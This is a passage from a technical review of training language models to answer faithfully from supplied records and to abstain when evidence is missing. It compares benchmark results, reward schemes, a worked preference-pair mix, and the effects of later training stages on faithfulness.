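Fine-tuning brought most of the improvement, and DPO added almost nothing for Llama. Answer length mattered more. Answers from memory were originally longer than answers from the passages, and training without matching the lengths lowered Baichuan's score on helpful passages by 26 points. A dataset with equal numbers of each kind of pair isn't balanced if one kind of answer is always longer.

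### Evidence from answering and abstaining

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) tests how to balance answers with abstentions. It introduces PFaithBench, a test with 3,344 questions. Each question comes with a sufficient context, which contains the answer, and an insufficient one, which is nearly the same but lacks a key fact. A model passes an item only if it answers correctly from the sufficient context and abstains on the insufficient one.

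In one item, the sufficient context falsely says that the singer Camila Cabello's native language is Catalan. Llama 3.3 70B noted the oddity but followed the text and answered "Catalan". When the sentence was missing, it inferred "Spanish" from her birthplace instead of abstaining. A test with only the sufficient context would have missed this failure to abstain.

Of the 39 models in the study, 35 answered when the evidence was insufficient more often than they abstained when it was sufficient. Gemma 4 31B, for example, answered in 23.0% of cases with insufficient evidence and abstained in 7.5% of cases with sufficient evidence.

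The training experiments use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement-learning method, instead of preference pairs. GRPO samples several answers to the same input, scores each one, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The rewards were as follows.

| Response | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
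| Abstention | −1 | +1 |

A correct answer loses a point when the context is insufficient, because the model must have remembered or guessed it. With a sufficient context, a wrong answer scores better than an abstention. That scoring would be a poor choice for medical records.

One experiment varied where the two kinds of context came from. Some questions needed facts from several passages (multi-hop), and others needed only one (single-hop). The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

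| Training data | Multi-hop: answered without evidence | Multi-hop: abstained despite evidence | Single-hop: answered without evidence | Single-hop: abstained despite evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 6.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| Sufficient multi-hop, insufficient single-hop | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| Insufficient multi-hop, sufficient single-hop | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
| Both contexts for every question | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

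When the sources were mismatched, the model largely learned to answer one type of question and abstain on the other. Similarly, if all the intact records in a dataset describe museums and all the incomplete ones describe restaurants, the model might abstain whenever someone asks about a restaurant.

Another experiment varied the share of training examples with a sufficient context. These are averages over PFaithBench's four parts, again for Llama 3.1 8B.

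| Share with a sufficient context | Passed both versions | Answered without evidence | Abstained despite evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 74% |
| 25% | 53% | 16% | 16% |
| 50% | 62% | 13% | 14% |
| 75% | 49% | 37% | 6% |
| 100% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0% |

Training on one kind alone produced almost exactly the blanket habits in the table of museum pairs. An even split worked best here, but how much worse an uneven one did depended on the reward. Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring wrong answers to sufficient contexts at −1, the same as abstentions. With 25% sufficient contexts in training, this change cut the share of items passed on one part of the test from 67.0% to 1.4%. A wrong attempt no longer scored better than an abstention, so training probably did little to encourage the model to start answering. With 75% sufficient contexts, the harsher reward raised the share from 55.4%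 to 65.0%. A builder should therefore choose the proportions and the penalties together.

Some of the training labels may also have been wrong. A language model rewrote the single-hop contexts to remove the evidence, and people rejected about 24% of its rewrites for the test set. Nobody checked the rewrites in the training data.

### Matched versions or balanced coverage

It is less clear whether the intact and incomplete versions must describe the same museum or the dataset only needs many of each. Yang and Yeung found that their model learned nearly as well when each decision appeared on different items, but *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* reports worse results with unmatched pairs.

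The PFaithBench experiment with mismatched sources doesn't settle this, because it both broke up the matched contexts and tied each label to a type of question. A fairer comparison would use both types of question with both labels, but never show the same question twice. The runs with 50% sufficient contexts may be close to this. On multi-hop questions, Llama 3.1 8B passed 59.1% of items after that training and 61.0% after training on matched contexts. Qwen3 4B passed 46.4% and 60.5%, a much larger gap. But the paper doesn't report whether the 50% runs kept each question's two contexts together, so the gap may have another cause.

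Balanced coverage is probably enough when nothing about the question predicts the right response. That condition is easy to arrange in an artificial task but hard in a real database, where the museums with missing years tend to be small and obscure. If a builder takes the incomplete records from these museums and the intact ones from famous museums, the model can learn to abstain on unfamiliar names. Matched versions rule out this shortcut and any other that depends on the question, including ones the builder hasn't noticed.

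Matching reduces variety, because three versions each of 1,000 records cover fewer museums than one version each of 3,000. A builder with plenty of records could match some of them and choose the versions of the others at random, but matching all of them is safer when records are scarce.

### A worked mix for 1,000 records

The following mix is an illustration, and no experiment has tested it. It is meant for a model that should report what the database says, point out contradictory rows, and abstain if the database doesn't contain the answer.

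| Records | Versions of each record | Pairs per record | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Intact; year changed; year removed | 6 | 4,800 |
| 100 | Two rows that agree; two rows that disagree | 2 | 200 |
| 100 | Year only in the architect's table; year in neither table | 2 | 200 |

The first 800 records use the six pairs described earlier. The next 100 have two pairs each. When the rows agree, "1931" is chosen and "The rows disagree" is rejected, and when they don't, the two answers are swapped. The last 100 do the same with "1931" and an abstention, so that the model learns to look in the other table before it abstains. The dataset has 5,200 pairs in all.

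Abstaining is the right response to 900 of the 2,800 distinct inputs (32%). This is below the 50% that worked best in PFaithBench, but that result was for GRPO, which learns from inputs, whereas DPO learns from comparisons. Abstentions appear in 3,400 of the pairs and are the chosen answer in exactly half of them, so a model gains nothing by favouring or avoiding them in general.

Without the records, every pair has an exact opposite, so a classifier that sees only the answers should score about 50% on this dataset.

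The questions should cover several fields. Suppose a museum's record lacks the opening year but still contains a renovation year, 1968, and some pairs have "1968" as the rejected answer to when the museum opened. Other pairs should then ask when the museum was last renovated and have "1968" as the chosen answer. Otherwise the model could learn never to say "1968".

After training, the builder should count how many held-out museums the model gets right in all three versions. If a model is right 90% of the time on each version and its errors are independent, it gets all three right for only 73% of museums. If most of the failures are needless abstentions, the builder can give more weight to the pairs in which such an abstention is the rejected answer. If most are invented years, the builder can give more weight to the pairs from incomplete records.

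## Do models trained on such pairs give fewer unsupported answers elsewhere?

A test on held-out museums shows whether a model has learned the intended behaviour from its preference pairs, but not how it will handle a hospital table or a product catalogue that someone else wrote. Studies of preference pairs offer three levels of evidence.

1. *Telling the two answers apart.* The trained model reads a new pair and ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one.
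2. *Answering held-out items made by the same recipe.* The model writes its own answers about new museums, whose records the same program has altered or emptied.
3. *Answering freely on data built by others.* The model writes its own answers to questions with different fields, wording and errors.

Success at the first level shows that the pairs contain a usable signal and that the model learned it. That signal may be a shortcut, and a model that ranks "1931" above "1913" may still write "1932". The second level tests what the model writes, but the test shares any shortcut in the recipe. For example, if the builder's program always writes `"opened": null` when it removes a year, the model may learn to abstain whenever it reads "null", and then invent a year for a database that leaves the field out. Only the third level, which uses an outside test, would reveal this problem. A low score there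 may also arise because the outside test expects different wording or follows a different rule about conflicts.

### How far the pair-building studies went

Ovcharov's work on Ukrainian citations has results only at the first level, where ranking accuracy was 99.7%. Five other methods have results at the second and third levels.

| Method | Items from the same recipe or dataset | Items built by others |
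|---|---|---|
| SCOPE (Duong and colleagues) | More faithful descriptions of tables and records | In a rerun by Si and colleagues, worse short answers about altered passages |
| Context-DPO | Followed altered passages more often | Little change on TruthfulQA, which supplies no passages |
| F-DPO | Far fewer answers with low factuality scores | A slightly higher hallucination rate for one model on AlpacaEval |
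| When2Call | Rarely preferred a call when it had no tools | Far fewer needless calls on BFCL |
| DPO by Kovalenko and Redchych | Fewer unapproved actions, but fewer completed tasks | More needless calls on BFCL |

The only clear gain in the last column is for tool calls. The TruthfulQA result is weaker than it looks, because *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that the test has leaked into training data and that some of its reference answers are wrong. The gains in TrueBrief were smaller for larger models, so a small model's gain on other tasks may not carry over to a large one.

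Using the matched contexts of PFaithBench, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary questions and also tested it on questions from a different source, ConFiQA, whose passages contain altered facts. The share of these items on which the model got both versions right rose from 19.1% to 42.4%. This is encouraging because the training contexts had no altered facts. But the training didn't use preference pairs, and the method of removing evidence was much the same in training and testing. The adapted ConFiQA items also wouldn't be an outside test for Context-DPO, because its preference pairs come from ConFiQA.

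### Outside tests for altered, conflicting and incomplete inputs

FaithEval has 4,992 questions with contexts, in three groups that match the museum's altered, conflicting and incomplete records. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a collection of safety tests, explains how to score each group. *Thomson* (2026), which is aimed at legal work, uses two of the groups.

| Context | Example | Expected answer |
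|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | Gives 2009 figures for people who drive alone but only 2015 figures for carpooling, and the question asks which group was larger in 2009 | "Unknown" |
| Inconsistent | Two documents give a character different names | "Conflict" |
| Counterfactual | States that wood is magnetic | Whatever follows from that statement |

About 2,400 of FaithEval's items are unanswerable, 1,500 are inconsistent, and roughly 1,000 are counterfactual. Each group has its own questions, so a model that always answers "unknown" would get full marks on the unanswerable group. A builder therefore has to report all three scores together. In the counterfactual group, FaithEval expects answers to follow the context even when it is false, so a model trained to question doubtful records would lose points there.

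*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test of how models handle missing information. It combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in total. In one question, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the model is asked how much to give but isn't told the dog's weight. Other questions rest on false premises, have no known answer or depend on recent events. The researchers made some of the questions by taking mathematics and science problems and deleting everything before the final question, which is close to deleting a field from a record.

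Most surprisingly, the researchers found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which other developers had trained them. The reasoning models often gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning expressed doubt, and letting them reason for longer generally made this worse. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. The researchers chose it because the models they tested seldom abstained wrongly, but that may not hold for a model trained on abstention pairs, so a builder should also report how many answerable questions the model refuses.

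The reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* are now old, but newer ones often have the same weakness. PFaithBench includes 12 Qwen models that can run with or without a thinking step. With thinking on, 10 of the 12 answered more often when the evidence was missing.

| Model | Thinking | Answered without evidence | Abstained despite evidence | Right on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | Off | 27.9% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
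| Qwen3.6 27B | On | 56.6% | 2.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Off | 32.1% | 5.6% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | On | 17.3% | 8.6% | 64.4% |

Qwen3.5 9B is an exception. With thinking on, it had the best score of all 39 entries in the test, although it still failed more than a third of the items. Reasoning evidently doesn't have to harm abstention. Zhang and colleagues suspect the harm comes from training that rewards right answers and treats a justified abstention like a wrong answer.

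### A test with a fully known world

Public test sets can leak into training data, and people have to check their labels. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids these problems by generating questions from simulated worlds, where a program can determine the right answer. The *reference world* is the complete true state, the *view function* determines what the model is shown, and the *conflict policy* determines which source counts when two disagree. For a museum application, these would be the whole database, the fields in the prompt and the builder's rule for conflicting sources. Changing one part while keeping the others fixed shows which of them causes an error.

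The worlds are chess positions, the command histories of software agents, and small grids with rooms and objects. In the grids, a model might have to count the keys in a room or predict which doors a fire will reach. Some notice-boards contradict what the model has already observed, and the policy is to trust the observations. The table shows the share of wrong answers in the grids.

| Model | Reading the current view | Remembering earlier views | Predicting consequences | Recognizing missing information |
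|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 5.9% | 25.3% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 20.1% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 17.2% | 29.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 22.4% | 27.7% | 31.6% | 13.2% |

GPT-5.5 almost never misread the data it was given, so pairs that teach a similar model to copy "1931" correctly from a short record would add very little. There is more room for improvement on questions that take several steps. The low error rates on questions with missing information are less reassuring, because those questions offer "can't determine" as a possible answer. Models had more trouble deciding when to abstain in the command histories, which run to tens of thousands of characters.

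The input format also affected GPT-4o's error rate. It was wrong 6.8% of the time when given a list of objects and 13.6% of the time when given a map drawn in text characters. A builder who trains a model on JSON records should therefore test it on at least one other format.

### What remains hard in tables and triples

Neither a simulated grid nor a Wikipedia passage has the errors of a real spreadsheet. In their study of imperfect tables, Zhang and colleagues used 154 questions whose tables contained missing values, impossible values, outliers, inconsistent formats or contradictions between cells. Human reviewers identified every error that could affect the answer. The models then answered each question under three conditions:

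- raw, with the table as it was;
- error-marked, with a marker around each of these errors and an instruction to correct the value or leave out its row;
- repaired, with the corrections already made and the unusable rows removed.

| Model | Could run code? | Raw | Error-marked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | No | 16.2% | 18.8% | 29.2% |
| Qwen Plus | Yes | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
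| MiniMax-M2.5 | No | 35.7% | 31.8% | 67.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Yes | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | 18.8% | 22.7% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Yes | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |

None of the six changes from raw to error-marked tables was statistically clear. The models were nearly perfect with code and a repaired table, but without code they often failed even on the repaired table, probably because they miscalculated.

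The three conditions would make a good test for a model trained on preference pairs. If its score rises only on raw tables, it has probably become better at finding errors. If its score also rises on marked tables, it has become better at handling errors. A rise on repaired tables suggests better calculation, which is unrelated to faithfulness. A score on raw tables alone would not distinguish between these improvements.

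New pairs may be better aimed at handling errors in a table than at finding them. When Zhang and colleagues had Qwen Plus inspect five shuffled versions of each table, it found every relevant error in 78.7% of the tables that had any, compared with 58.9% for five inspections in the original order. But even when it had found them all and had detailed instructions for handling them, 39 of its 111 final answers were wrong. In the museum's visitor table, a useful rejected answer would point out that Wednesday's total of −50 is impossible and then include it in the average anyway.

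Models can also fail when the data are clean and contain the answer. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, looked for the cause inside Llama 2 7B. They asked it 5,000 questions about films and supplied about 20 triples for each, including those linking the question to its answer. They calculated two numbers for every response.

The first number is the share of the model's attention that goes to the linking triples minus the share that goes to the rest of the input. (Attention is how a model weighs earlier tokens.) The median was 0.727, so about 86% of the attention went to the linking triples. The second number measures how closely the model's internal vectors for the answer resemble its vectors for the supporting triples. The researchers divided the responses at the median of each number.

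| Attention to the linking triples | Resemblance to the supporting triples | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0% |
| High | Low | 10.9% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate when they attend too much to the linking triples as a shortcut and when their internal vectors don't resemble the evidence closely enough. The second claim has better support. When resemblance was low, responses with more attention to the linking triples had half the hallucination rate, whereas a harmful shortcut would have raised it. It is also unclear why attending to the triples that hold the answer should be a fault.

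Both effects are small and offer at most a possible warning signal. The correlations with hallucination were about 0.05 for attention and 0.15 for resemblance, so even resemblance accounts for only roughly 2% of the variation. The researchers tested one old model and counted any response that didn't match the reference answer as a hallucination.

### Can a later stage of training undo the gain?

Developers rarely release a model straight after training it on hallucination pairs. A common order is supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on general preferences, then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Each later stage can change what the model learned earlier.

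Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (*Emergent Unfaithfulness*, 2026) measured this for summaries. They wrote 940 pairs of documents from shared templates. In each pair, one document reports a claim that models accept, and the other reports an opposing claim, such as a medical falsehood, a social prejudice or incorrect mathematics. The model only has to summarize the document. A summary is faithful if it reports the claim unchanged, even if it adds a separate note of disagreement. The *FaithGap* is the percentage of faithful summaries for the accepted claims minus the percentage for the opposing ones.

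The researchers had access to models from each training stage of two open families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. The table gives the FaithGap in percentage points.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

DPO at least doubled the gap in every model, and reinforcement learning did not come close to closing it. The errors also became harder to notice. On safety topics, Tülu 3 70B reversed the document's claim without warning in 6.2% of summaries before DPO and 46.9% after. These documents present their claims as findings of large studies, which probably makes the problem look worse than it is in practice. On 328 real posts with health misinformation, a different set of models still wrote many unfaithful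 summaries, but most of these softened the claim and almost none reversed it.

The problem may come from the preference pairs rather than DPO itself, since DPO trains a model towards whatever the pairs reward. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that general preference data often mark a faithful summary of a harmful claim as the worse answer. To check this, they trained their own models with and without safety data. Removing the safety data cut the gap after DPO from 40.4 to 32.9 points on safety topics, but raised it from 20.8 to 25.0 on factual and mathematical ones. Safety data therefore explain only part of the problem.

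The researchers also scored faithful and unfaithful responses with the reward model that Tülu's developers released. It scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics, where models have learned no firm answer, but in only 23.1% of pairs on altered facts. A pair that rewards "1913" because the altered record gives that year therefore teaches the opposite of what this reward model usually rewards. If a builder trains on such pairs first and then on preferences scored this way, the second stage will probably push the model back towards "1931", at least for museums famous enough that the model has learned the real year.

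Better pairs can prevent this damage. Zahraei and colleagues started from the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B and replaced the usual DPO data with 1,119 pairs. In each pair, the chosen answer was a faithful summary of an opposing document. The resulting model had a gap of 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the usual DPO model under the same conditions.

However, the new pairs don't seem to have made the model more faithful than it was before DPO. On safety topics, the model trained on them summarized 85.0% of the opposing documents faithfully, compared with 86.0% before any preference training and 55.2% after the usual DPO. The researchers also didn't test whether the new model kept the safety and general abilities that models learn from the usual DPO data. The new pairs replaced the usual ones instead of following them, so the experiment can't show whether a short final stage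 of training on the new pairs would restore a finished model's faithfulness.

The last stage of training may also weaken abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues followed Tülu 3 8B through its training and found that reinforcement learning on checkable problems reduced abstention. This fits with Yin and colleagues' finding that models invented tools more often after reinforcement learning. The effect isn't inevitable, though, since NVIDIA's reinforcement learning reduced tool hallucination about as much as DPO did.

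None of these experiments trains a model on hallucination pairs, runs another stage and then measures how much of the gain remains. Until one does, it is safer to put the pairs in the last preference stage, mixed with the general data so that the model keeps its other abilities. If reinforcement learning follows, it should reward justified abstentions and answers that follow the record. The builder should also save a copy of the model after every stage and run the same outside tests on each, so that a drop in scores can be traced to the stage that caused it. The obvious first remedy is to add some of the pairs, or matching rewards, to that stage.
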